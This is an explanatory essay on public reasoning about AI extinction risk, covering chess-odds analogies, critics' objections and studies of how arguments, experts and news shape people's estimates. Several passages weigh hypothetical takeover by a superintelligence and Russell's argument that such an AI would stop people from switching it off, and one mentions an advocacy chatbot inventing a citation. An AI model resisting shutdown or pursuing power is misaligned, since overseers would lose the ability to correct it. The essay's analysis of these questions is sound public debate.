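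Leela also played much better against humans in fast games. At rook odds, its results correspond to a rating of 2,909 in blitz, where each player has only a few minutes, but 2,321 in classical chess. At queen odds in blitz, a human now needs a rating of about 2,400, close to International Master strength, to break even. That is about 900 points above the 1,500 predicted for AlphaZero without its queen. But if slower play lowers Leela's rating by the same 600 points at queen odds, its classical level would be about 1,800, and a grandmaster would still score about 98%. The old prediction therefore underestimated the engine in fast games but may be roughly right for slow ones.

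Humanity would start with much more than an extra rook, since people own the factories, power stations and weapons. But a superintelligence could probably think far faster than people, which would make the contest more like blitz chess. On the other hand, Leela's developers had two years and about a million games to improve its play against humans, while an AI trying to take over the world might get no practice.

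More encouragingly, participants in the queen-for-knight games found it fairly easy to draw, because Leela would usually allow a repetition of moves when it was still far behind. Draws didn't help anyone win the prize, but the equivalent of a draw against AI would be an acceptable outcome for humanity.

### What a game of chess takes for granted

Even at odds, a chess game settles in advance most of what people disagree about when they discuss AI risk.

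| In chess | Between people and a powerful AI |
|---|---|
| One side's gain is the other's loss | Aims may conflict, overlap or be unrelated |
| There is a single game with a result | There may be many encounters, and people can learn from the early ones |
| Both sides start with equal forces | People start with almost all the physical resources |
| Both players have agreed to play | People can decline to build the AI or try to stop it |
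| Each player is alone | People may have other AIs on their side |
| Both players see the whole board | Each side lacks information about the other |

Most of these differences favour humanity, but some could change. Companies give AI systems access to money, computers and machinery to make them useful, so an AI might not need to win those resources. Other AIs could help people, and a weaker AI can sometimes beat a stronger one, as when AlphaZero lost 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish. But the AIs helping people might have dangerous aims of their own. People can learn from many small failures only if no early failure is fatal.

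The assumption of opposed aims matters most. In Yudkowsky's story, Humman appeals to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Suppose one country takes 60 minutes to make a sausage and 120 to make a bun, while the other takes 2 minutes for a sausage and 1 for a bun. If they swap one sausage for one bun, the first country gets a bun for 60 minutes' work instead of 120, and the second gets a sausage for 1 minute's work instead of 2. An AI that is better than people at everything might likewise do better by trading with them than by fighting them.

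Tessa replies that the costs of trade can exceed the gains. The chess master, for example, would need longer to explain a question to Humman than to answer it himself. She adds that a much stronger party may profit more from taking its neighbour's land, as happened to Native Americans, than from trading, unless it cares about the people living there. Comparative advantage could therefore give a more capable AI a reason to cooperate with us, but cooperation might not be its best option.

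People also disagree about whether we could switch off a smarter AI instead of competing with it. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, argues that a superintelligence would anticipate any such attempt and take steps to prevent it. He thinks we could no more switch it off than beat AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, "just by putting stones on the right squares". But anyone at the power supply could have stopped AlphaGo in the middle of a winning game, because its skill extended only to the board. The comparison holds for an AI that understands its off switch and has some way to protect it. Operators can investigate whether a system has the abilities and access to do this while the switch still works.

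### How much room is there above us?

Some critics doubt the second step of the inference, that a superintelligence would be far above humanity. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski questions it in his talk "The Idea That Eats Smart People", published on Idle Words as *Superintelligence* (2016). He points out that "intelligence" can mean skill with language, skill at designing AI, an understanding of people or the ability to predict events. Without a definition, nobody knows whether engineers can keep increasing it. Human intelligence might also be a compromise, in which case a much smarter being would suffer in some other way.

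Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, went further and called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than we do, so by Kelly's reasoning we could not call ourselves smarter than them. Yet they depend on us for their survival, not the other way around. Russell agrees that some comparisons are meaningless, such as asking whether AlphaGo is smarter than Google's search engine. His reply shows only that a species can be ahead in the ways that matter for control without being ahead in every way.

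Other sceptics accept that AI will be faster and remember more but deny that it could have thoughts beyond our reach. They argue that humans are universal learners, who can understand anything given enough time and paper. This may be true, but in a contest with a time limit, humans could lose before they understood what the AI was doing. A medieval general might have understood gunpowder after a year of lessons, but he could still have lost a battle to an army that already used it.

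There are decent reasons to think that intelligence could go well beyond the human level. People built civilizations soon, in evolutionary terms, after they became able to, so human brains may be close to the minimum that a civilization requires. A brain also has to fit through a mother's pelvis and run on about 20 watts, while a data centre has neither restriction. These arguments don't show how much more a being could do with greater intelligence.

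A more practical objection is that extra intelligence eventually stops helping. Nobody can predict the weather a year ahead by thinking harder, because tiny errors in today's measurements grow too fast. Elections and wars may be similar. A superintelligence planning to take over the world would have to work with incomplete information, just as people do, and a plan that depends on how millions of people react can go wrong in ways that a game of Go can't.

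Experiments also take time. If a share *x* of the time spent developing a new technology goes to something other than thinking, even infinitely fast thinking can speed up development by a factor of at most 1/*x*. For example, if a project is 80% thought and 20% laboratory work, an AI that needed no time to think could finish it at most five times as fast.

But the calculation treats *x* as fixed, and better thinking can reduce it. Biologists used to work out a protein's shape by making a quantity of it and studying it with X-rays. Now an AI, AlphaFold, predicts many shapes from the genetic sequence. An AI could also run many experiments at once. These limits make it less plausible that an AI could take over the world within days of its creation, but they are less reassuring over a decade.

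The limits also matter less if Cappelen and colleagues are right that millions of human-level AIs could be enough for a catastrophe. Someone who rejects the idea of a godlike mind would still have to consider that possibility.

### Cats, emus and presidents

Another objection is that intelligence doesn't bring power. Cegłowski imagines the physicist Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier. However long Hawking studied cats, he couldn't persuade an unwilling one to go in. Einstein was able-bodied and could have used force, but the outcome would then have depended more on the cat's claws than on his physics. Cegłowski also notes that in the 1930s Australia sent soldiers with machine guns to kill emus that were damaging farms, but the birds scattered and survived.

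These examples are good evidence against the idea that the smarter side wins every encounter, but they are less convincing about the long run. Cats win some fights over carriers, but people decide where most pet cats live and whether they breed. The emus survived a small operation that Australia could abandon without serious consequences, and humans have wiped out many other species without trying to. An AI also wouldn't have to talk people into everything, since it could act directly through computers.

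The most intelligent people don't run the world. Few presidents or dictators are as good at physics as a good physicist, and they have power largely because many other people accept their authority. If power depends on trust and cooperation, an AI that is brilliant at science might have very little power.

But people differ from one another in intelligence much less than they differ from other animals. The difference between a president and a physicist may be too small to have much effect on who holds power, while the difference between humans and gorillas is why humans keep gorillas in zoos. Persuading people and building alliances are also mental skills, so a superintelligence as defined here would have them. The objection is stronger against AI that is superhuman only at mathematics and programming. The objection also makes another route to catastrophe more plausible, in which people gradually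 give authority to AI systems that have earned their trust.

Cegłowski's last example is a former roommate, the smartest person he ever met, who spent his time lying around and playing video games. The roommate is a good counterexample to the idea that intelligence by itself creates a desire for power, and an AI might be equally unambitious. But companies are unlikely to sell an AI that does nothing. They train their systems to complete tasks and want them to keep going when they meet an obstacle, so the roommate is a poor guide to the systems they are trying to build.

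### When AI surpasses people at their own work

A few people have themselves lost to a more capable machine. Lee Sedol, one of the world's greatest Go players, lost to AlphaGo four games to one in 2016. He retired from professional play in 2019. He told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that he would not be at the top even if he became the best human player, because AI was "an entity that cannot be defeated".

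Lee's defeat is evidence about AI's abilities. Russell uses it to illustrate the moment when people realize that AI is advancing faster than they expected, and someone who has had such a moment can reasonably take the first step of the argument for AI risk more seriously. The defeat is not evidence for the other two steps, because AlphaGo had no aims that conflicted with Lee's life outside the match and didn't try to stop anyone from turning it off.

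Feeling small beside an AI can be appropriate even if humanity never loses control of it. In a passage that Russell quotes, Alan Turing imagined in 1951 that people might keep intelligent machines under control, for instance by turning off the power at the right moments. Even then, he thought, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". People in Turing's example are humbled but still in control, so the feeling does not show that humanity will lose control.

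Not everyone who loses to a machine gives up. Chess engines have been stronger than human players for decades, and many people still play them for fun. By December 2025, versions of the Leela engine that play with a handicap had played more than a million games on the website Lichess, according to Leela Chess Zero, and in about 70% of them Leela started without its queen. With a large enough handicap, an ordinary player can have an interesting game against an engine that no human could beat on equal terms, but a mathematician trying to prove a theorem before an AI does can't ask for a handicap.

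## Feeling less able than the people who argue about AI

Non-experts can also feel outmatched by other people. Anyone who reads about AI risk soon finds writers who know more mathematics, have thought about the subject for twenty years and have an answer to every objection. Someone who keeps losing arguments to them can be sure only that they are better at arguing, not that they are right.

Some people who feel less able than those who argue about AI conclude that they should be afraid because cleverer people are afraid. Others conclude that they should ignore the whole subject, because a clever enough person could talk them into anything. Online forums contain good examples of both responses. These examples show how people reason but not how common each response is, because few people write long posts about their fear of AI.

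### Borrowed fear

After a few months in an online community that discusses AI risk, one newcomer was shaken by how hopeless its members seemed. The newcomer thought it wise to be concerned when smarter people start getting scared, even without fully understanding the danger. Someone who replied defended this deference by comparing it to believing in the Big Bang. They couldn't explain the physics but believed it because physicists seemed reliable and many other people judged them reliable. This person believed in the danger from AI for the same kind of reason, and a friend outside the community had also found the grim talk credible.

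The comparison is weaker than it looks, because physicists broadly agree about the Big Bang and AI researchers don't agree about extinction. The friend, who had heard the case from someone who already believed it, was also a poor check.

As well as deferring to people they thought cleverer, the newcomer listed the assumptions the pessimists seemed to be making and noticed that researchers dispute most of them. They reasoned that if the case for each assumption were strong, most intelligent researchers would have accepted it by now. So their trust in cleverer people gave them reason to fear that the pessimists were right, but also reason to doubt it, because other researchers disagreed.

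A content writer with a degree in English literature addressed another forum post to people smarter than herself. At first she had worried that ChatGPT would take her job. After hearing warnings from Hinton and then Yudkowsky, she spent a month searching for an article saying that most experts expected something milder. She found surveys with low estimates, but she also kept finding experts convinced that everyone would soon die. By the time she wrote, she was spending every free second looking up the estimates of anyone who sounded credible. She said it was like getting diagnoses from about 30 different doctors. Her family and friends thought the whole thing was ridiculous, and she found it hard to save money or look for a better job.

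A patient who gets thirty conflicting diagnoses has good reason to distrust any doctor who sounds certain, because most of the diagnoses must be wrong. But if one doctor says she will be dead in three years, she will probably remember that diagnosis best.

### Six experts

Suppose five experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% and a sixth puts it at 95%. A non-expert who wants to defer to all six can combine their answers in several ways.

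| What the listener does | Resulting estimate |
|---|---|
| Takes the median | 5% |
| Takes the geometric mean of the odds | about 12% |
| Takes the average | 20% |
| Gives half the weight to the sixth expert | 50% |
| Remembers only the sixth expert | 95% |

The average is (5 × 5% + 95%) ÷ 6, or 20%. To find the geometric mean of the odds, the listener first converts each probability to odds, so 5% becomes 1/19 and 95% becomes 19. The product of the six odds is 1/19⁴, and its sixth root is about 1/7.1, or a probability of about 12%.

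The average is the right choice for someone who thinks exactly one of the experts understands the matter but doesn't know which. The geometric mean gives more weight to experts who are confident that the risk is tiny. If one of the five changed their answer from 5% to 0.1%, the average would fall only from 20% to 19%, while the geometric mean would fall from 12% to 7%. On about 850 questions that a forecasting website has settled, the geometric mean was slightly more accurate than the average, but giving more weight to better forecasters helped more than changing the formula did. None of those questions can have been about human extinction.

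The last two rows of the table show what can happen to someone who never does the calculation. The sixth expert gives more interviews, tells a more vivid story and sounds surer. A listener who spends half their time on that expert may end up near 50%. If they forget the others, they will end up near 95%, even though believing an expert is what deference seems to require.

Reading more can make this worse. If one expert in six says 95%, a person who listens to one random expert has a 17% chance of hearing that figure. The chance rises to 52% after four experts and 84% after ten. Someone who always keeps the most frightening estimate will therefore probably grow more afraid as they read more, even if expert opinion stays the same. The content writer's habit of checking everyone's estimates exposed her to this effect.

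An experiment shows that some people do adopt a single figure. For *Communication of Ambiguous Risk Information* (1991), Viscusi, Magat and Huber recruited 646 people at a North Carolina shopping mall and asked them to choose between two places to live. Participants read two conflicting studies of the risk of nerve disease from pollution in one place and got a single exact figure for the other. The researchers adjusted that figure until the two places seemed equally attractive.

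When the studies gave 110 and then 240 cases per million, the median person treated them as equivalent to 180, close to the average of 175. But 13 of the 58 people in that group gave the lower figure no weight and answered 240. Among the 29 people who read the higher figure first, only one answered 240, and four answered 110. So the extreme answers partly reflect a tendency to go with the figure read last. A later study by the same researchers, *Smoking Status and Public Responses to Ambiguous Scientific Risk Evidence* (1999), also found that people give too much weight to the higher estimate, particularly when experts disagree.

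Some of the 13 may have been cautious rather than convinced, since they were choosing where to live. The two studies' estimates also differed by a factor of only about two, while estimates of extinction risk differ far more. Most people in the experiment took both studies into account, and a person who does the same with AI will end up well below 95%.

### Refusing to be persuaded

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described the opposite reaction in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, and found him obviously right. The rebuttals then seemed obviously right too, and so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth when he read other cranks. Their theories were almost as convincing as Velikovsky's but contradicted one another, so some of the theories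 he found convincing had to be false. He decided he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history and would believe the professors of archaeology.

Alexander thinks that most people should do this most of the time. Politicians and swindlers can exploit a person whom any good talker can persuade, so that person is better off rejecting every conclusion that sounds weird. Extinction by superintelligence sounds weird, so many people who dismiss a good argument for AI risk may be following a sensible rule.

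He supports the rule with a point about probability. If a false argument would sound just as convincing to someone as a true one, the fact that it convinces them is no evidence that it is true. In terms of odds,

new odds = old odds × (chance that a true argument convinces me ÷ chance that a false one does).

Suppose someone thinks a claim has a 5% chance of being true, then hears an argument for it that convinces them. If true arguments convince them 90% of the time and false ones do too, they should stay at 5%. If false arguments convince them only 45% of the time, they should move to about 10%, and if only 9% of the time, to about 34%. Ignoring arguments completely is therefore right only for people who can't tell good ones from bad ones at all. Alexander trusts his own reasoning on most subjects and gives up on it only in fields he knows little about and where false arguments are notoriously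 persuasive.

AI risk resembles such a field in some ways, since the arguments are long and clever and nobody can test the conclusion safely. Kestin and Soares also found that the people least familiar with the subject changed their estimates most after the Harvard book talk. But Alexander could defer to professors who agreed that Velikovsky was wrong. Someone who defers to professors of AI will find Hinton and Bengio on one side and LeCun on the other, with a typical researcher's estimate around 5% or 10%. Deferring to them would make most people more concerned about AI.

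Refusing to listen also leaves people with whatever they believed before, whether they have never worried about AI or have been terrified of it since they were fourteen. To follow the rule consistently, they must also reject clever arguments that reassure them.

People who take strange arguments seriously are more likely to fall for cranks, but Alexander acknowledges that they are also the only ones who can discover that everybody else is wrong about something basic. He admires doctors for ignoring exciting new studies until repeated trials have confirmed them. That works for a drug, but it can't be used to judge the risk of human extinction, which nobody can test in repeated trials.

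### An outsider who argued back

A professional forecaster of financial prices, who knew little about programming, read several of Yudkowsky's main articles and explained on a forum why they hadn't convinced him. He agreed that superintelligence might arrive within a few years, and he thought that even a 5% risk would probably make AI the largest extinction risk of the next five years. But he couldn't understand how anyone could put the risk above 90%.

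He knew from his own work that forecasting anything with more than 90% confidence is very hard, and he didn't see how people who call AI a black box could be so sure what it contains. He also objected that even a superintelligence would need long experiments, for example to find a cancer cure in the venom of a rare Alaskan toad.

One reply to the point about confidence, similar to the argument about playing Carlsen, was that a person can be sure a cup of coffee will go cold without being able to predict its temperature in five minutes. But we know coffee cools because we have seen it happen many times, and the forecaster doubted that anyone knew what a superintelligence would tend to do.

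Another person put the risk at 70% and thought anyone below about 20% was being very unreasonable. A third pointed out that those two figures are quite close in terms of odds. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and 70% means odds of 7 to 3, which are about nine times as high. Going from 90% to 99% multiplies the odds by eleven, so it takes slightly stronger evidence than going from 20% to 70%. A non-expert who hears that their 20% is very unreasonable may think they have missed something enormous, when one or two pieces of fairly strong evidence could account for the difference.

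The forecaster complained mainly about the writing. He found the articles too long and the jargon worse than in finance, where he thought jargon often serves to keep smart outsiders out of the discussion. Several people replied that technical terms are there for precision. One of them, whose job includes explaining technical results, said that an answer he can find in five minutes often takes more than a day to prepare for outsiders. Another said that a layperson who had heard a complete explanation would no longer be a layperson. But most replies disputed his views on AI instead of discussing why the articles had failed to persuade him, and at least one reader found their defensive tone disturbing.

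His post suggests an alternative to adopting other people's fear or refusing to engage. He didn't know how engineers train AI systems, but he knew a lot about overconfident forecasts, so he focused on that part of the case. Many non-experts could do something similar. A diplomat can judge claims about treaties, and a factory manager can judge claims about how quickly a machine could build other machines. But a skill may not transfer. Price forecasters soon learn whether they were right, so a rule of thumb from the markets may be a poor guide to an event that can happen only once.

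### How much people think they know

Most Americans don't seem to feel ignorant about AI in general. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults, in which 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50% in late 2024. Respondents then judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and scored 48% on average. Random guessing would have scored about 50%, although 48% is a better result if people could also answer that they weren't sure.

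People who used AI every day were much more confident but hardly better informed. Among them, 82% said they understood the basics, but their average score was 49%. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, concluded that using AI seems to raise confidence much faster than knowledge. Confident people may also be more likely to start using AI, and a single survey can't separate the two explanations. In April 2026, YouGov found a somewhat larger difference on an easier test, in which 41% of daily users knew that "LLM" stands for "large language model", compared with 34% of all adults.

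Confidence doesn't seem to protect people from worry. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults. The survey didn't measure whether people feel lost when two professors disagree about whether an AI would resist shutdown.

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore, most of whom used chatbots every day. Participants who had little confidence in their own judgement often deferred to the chatbot and measured their own worth by its performance. A woman the researchers call Lila kept revising work emails with ChatGPT and then blamed herself for wasting time. She believed that "whatever ChatGPT produces is so much better than what I can do", and said she had doubted herself in this way all her life. A confident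 salesman called Teddy, by contrast, switched to another chatbot when ChatGPT got stuck.

Lila's case suggests that how much people defer depends on what they think of themselves, as well as on how much the other side knows. But she felt inferior to a machine, not to experts, and Google funded the study, which had a small, unrepresentative sample. Confidence in daily life also didn't make participants feel they could influence what AI does to society. "I can't stop it", said Elsa, a German actor and writer.

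People's respect for science seems to have little to do with how risky they think AI is, which suggests that they don't get their views of its dangers mainly from scientists. In *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and scored them on a scale that combines trust in science, deference to scientists in public decisions, and confidence that science benefits society. Among those with low scores, 53% thought AI was very risky for society, compared with 44% of those with moderate scores and 48% of those with high scores. The share was also 48% among both the least and the most educated people.

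Respect for science was much more closely related to support for AI research, which rose from 50% among people with low scores to 75% among those with high scores. Part of this link comes from the scale itself, because people who think science benefits society tend to support research. The question about risk didn't mention extinction, so deference could still affect how people judge that risk.

Many people may also think that AI scientists know more than ordinary people do, but still not trust what those scientists say. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, asked Americans to rate scientists on a scale from 1 to 5. AI scientists scored 3.65 for competence, not far below the 3.91 for scientists in general, but only 2.97 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.56.

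### When deference makes sense

Everyone relies on experts for most of what they believe, usually with good reason. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) discusses the harder case of a layperson deciding which of two rival experts to believe. A person who can't follow the arguments can still ask whether an expert has been right before, has something to gain, or has support from others who reached the same view independently.

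AI risk does badly on most of these tests. Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction. AI companies and safety researchers both have something to gain. Field found that many AI experts also don't know some of the main ideas in AI safety.

Counting experts works only if they formed their opinions separately. If five of the six experts in the earlier example say 5% because they all read the same article, there are only two separate opinions, 5% and 95%. The median, the average and the geometric mean of the odds then all give 50%. If the five had each worked out the answer alone, their agreement would deserve much more weight. Goldman argues for this reason against simply siding with the larger number of experts. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that doing so is often a bad idea, but argues that experts who aren't independent can still add evidence. For example, a researcher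 who adopts a colleague's conclusion after looking hard for a mistake in the work has added some.

Two experiments in *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) suggest that telling people what scientists agree on can increase their support for AI research by making them perceive more agreement among scientists. On extinction, though, an honest message would have to report that experts disagree.

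*But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, advises readers to judge the arguments on both sides for themselves instead of deferring to experts. It treats the disagreement as a sign that the field is immature. An immature field is usually safe, because physicists who were still arguing about the nature of matter couldn't have built an atomic bomb. But AI companies can make ever more capable systems without understanding how they work.

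This is a good reply to people who think they can ignore the danger until the experts agree. But immaturity is also a reason to doubt any expert who is nearly certain of disaster. And the advice to judge the arguments doesn't much help someone who, like Alexander with Velikovsky, believes whichever side they heard last.

Such a person can decide how to act without knowing which expert is right. Axios compares the warnings from AI companies to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Most passengers would want Boeing to stop and investigate, even if other engineers disagreed. The comparison is imperfect, because Boeing can base its estimates on decades of flights, and people might lose much less by giving up a new aircraft than by giving up advanced AI. But it shows why a worried minority of experts can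 be enough to justify precautions. In the example of the six experts, even the median of 5% is far more risk than people would accept from an aircraft.

Deference fails when people rely on an expert for questions outside the expert's knowledge. A prediction that humanity has a 95% chance of dying combines a view about how AI systems behave with guesses about whether governments will agree on a ban and whether companies will slow down. An alignment researcher may know a great deal about AI systems but no more about governments than a well-informed voter. A non-expert who adopts the 95% figure also adopts the researcher's guesses about governments and companies, whose actions determine whether anything can be done.

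## What arguments, news and films do to people's estimates

Most people don't change their estimate of AI risk when researchers present them with the case for it. Those who do change it don't all become more worried. The way researchers ask for the estimate can affect it as much as the argument does.

### One short argument

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a poll of about 570 Americans in four rounds, the largest with 500 people. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity go extinct or lose most of its power. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was, and gave a second estimate.

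In the main round, 20% (about 100 people) raised their estimate, 15% (about 75) lowered it and 65% kept it. If each person who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points, a very small change given that the average answer was 24% and the median 11%.

In the first round, by contrast, participants were much more likely to lower their estimates than to raise them, often while saying they found the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts now thinks this happened because each argument was followed by a list of counterarguments. Among people who saw the counterarguments, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it, a split that chance would produce only about 1% of the time. In the two rounds without counterarguments, estimates rose overall.

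One reader of the results suggested adding a reply to each counterargument, which would help show whether people had weighed the objections or had taken their presence alone as a bad sign. Outside a survey, people often hear the case for AI risk together with objections, so the rounds with counterarguments may be closer to real life.

One of the eleven arguments was a dummy that AI Impacts presented as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, though its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It ranked third from last at raising participants' estimates of the risk, but they rated it the third most compelling. One participant rated one of the arguments 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. So people who call an argument for AI risk convincing may only mean that it was well put.

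The ranking of the arguments is also unreliable. If AI Impacts distributed them evenly, each had about 45 readers, of whom roughly nine raised their estimates and seven lowered them. The arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human processes going out of control, such as people using catastrophic tools. Arguments about dangerous new agents, including the second species argument, came next. This order fits the polls in which more people fear misuse than autonomous AI, but it could also be due to chance.

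An appeal to expert opinion did worst, although campaigners constantly use such appeals. The same reader pointed out that the argument gave 5% as an example of an expert estimate of the chance of extinction. More than half the participants had started above that, so they would have lowered their estimates if they had deferred to the experts.

The answer format also affected the results. Participants who used a slider raised and lowered their answers more often, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice. Those who chose from buttons gave much lower estimates than slider users, even before reading any argument. The buttons included "under 1%" and "1–5%", which may have made small answers seem more acceptable, much as the comparison with lightning did in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment.

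### An evening at Harvard

A longer encounter had a larger effect. At the Harvard event that Kestin and Soares studied, Soares spent about 13 minutes arguing that AI could cause extinction. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and AI safety researchers. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

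About 180 people came, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89. The mean estimate among those 89 rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Even here, 54 gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. The table leaves out one person who had never heard the arguments before.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
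|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group. Only two experts changed their answers, so the fall in their row could easily be due to chance. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have gained more from Kestin's objections, such as the argument that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing.

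All the groups started with about the same estimates, and the people who knew least left the most worried. This counts against the explanation that the experienced people had already heard the arguments and raised their estimates years ago, because they would then have started higher than the newcomers. Perhaps the effect of a first talk wears off, or further reading supplies objections, or newcomers who choose to attend a talk called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are unusually worried to begin with. A follow-up survey a few months later would have helped to separate these explanations.

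The size of the change is also uncertain. Participants chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the middle of its range, so someone who went from 59% to 61% would count as having moved 20 points. Some people may have given a higher answer because they felt it was expected, though the survey was anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If they were less impressed than those who stayed for the second, the average change is too high.

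The study had no comparison group that attended a different talk, and the speaker co-wrote both the study and the book. The question assumed that nobody would restrain the AI companies, so the event may have changed what people expected in that case without changing whether they thought anyone would step in.

Field's experts read a short passage instead of attending a talk, and their opinions hardly changed. One passage, which Field chose for its emotional force, was a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. A live conversation may be more persuasive than a text, or the Harvard audience may have been more willing to be persuaded.

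A chatbot can hold such a conversation with anyone. The makers of one that argues for AI risk asked users to score how far it had changed their minds, and the results made them optimistic. But users who leave a score may not be typical, and one who gave it a zero said they already agreed. A critic got the chatbot to cite a 69% figure that wasn't in the paper it named. Its makers admitted that it sometimes invents such details, but said that most conversations were about the arguments themselves. Another person asked whether the same method could persuade people that vaccines are dangerous. If it could, the chatbot's success in persuading people of AI risk would not be evidence that the risk is real.

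### Do warnings of extinction distract from other harms?

Some critics complain that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and false information. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this complaint into steps and questions each one. One step is that extinction talk increases hype and investment. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, which is that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the faster development then made people worry about extinction. Even if extinction talk did attract money, that wouldn't necessarily make anyone neglect present harms.

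Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk from AI distracts individual readers from its immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity, one read about immediate harms, one read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in content but not in style.

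Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, the usual 5% threshold would produce three or four false positives even if the headlines did nothing, so they also corrected their results for the number of tests. The table shows how ratings in the extinction group differed from those in the control group.

| What people rated | Experiment | Difference | Significant after correction? |
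|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | First | +0.28 | Yes |
| | Third | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | First | +0.18 | Yes |
| | Third | +0.12 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm if it happens (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | No, but very close |
| | Third | +0.11 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm within ten years (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | No |
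| | Third | +0.07 | No |

The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity for existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the third experiment, which used a ten-point scale, the difference was 0.31 and was not statistically significant after the correction. Only the −0.42 result suggests distraction, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. If anything, the first experiment suggests that warnings of extinction make people worry slightly more about everything else. That would fit the Clearer Thinking survey, in which people who worried about one AI problem tended to worry about the others.

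People in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Gilardi concluded in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that people are much more worried about present risks. The likelihood ratings support this, but participants rated the impact of existential harms, if they happened, about the same as that of immediate ones. Few people can believe that the end of humanity would matter no more than biased software. Someone who has already given job losses an eight or a nine on a ten-point scale has little room left to show how much worse extinction would be.

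*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a response from someone who takes extinction seriously, accepts the finding but objects that Hoes, when announcing it, called the danger "sci-fi doom". Because the finding suits that side of the argument, this acceptance is weaker evidence than a critic's would be.

The experiments measured what people thought immediately after reading five headlines. They couldn't show what years of such headlines do, or whether a newspaper that prints more about extinction prints less about discrimination. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanize AI, similarly treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effect on funding and regulators' attention. Although a reader can worry about two things at once, a regulator with ten inspectors has to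 choose what they inspect.

### How often the news mentions extinction

News can't affect people's estimates of existential risk from AI much if it rarely mentions that risk. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) examined English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Of 16,312 articles that reported some harm from AI, 7.24% mentioned an existential risk. About half covered harms to society, such as lost jobs and political deception, and a third legal matters and rights, such as privacy and discrimination.

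The 7.24% comes to about 1,180 articles, which is less than 3% of the 42,853 articles about AI that the researchers collected. The existential risk category was broad and also included AI acting against human interests and loss of control leading to war.

These numbers are approximate because an AI model did the sorting. When the researchers checked it against 1,060 examples they had labelled themselves, it had put about 15% in a plainly wrong category. They also couldn't retrieve most of the articles they had found, often because of paywalls, so the sample favours free news sites.

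Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* accuses journalists of feeding a panic about AI that is far more extreme than earlier alarm about social media. The count offers little evidence that extinction dominated the news in those years. It doesn't refute Freethink either, because one frightening front page may affect readers more than fifty reports on copyright. The count also ends almost two years before Coxon resigned.

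Articles about AI focused more on danger after ChatGPT's release. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found language related to danger in 37.7% of articles before the release and 44.8% afterwards. The count included words such as "safe", so an article about safe AI for hospitals could be part of the increase. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes research on three newspapers, all of which commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. These comparisons can suggest catastrophe to readers even if an article never mentions extinction.

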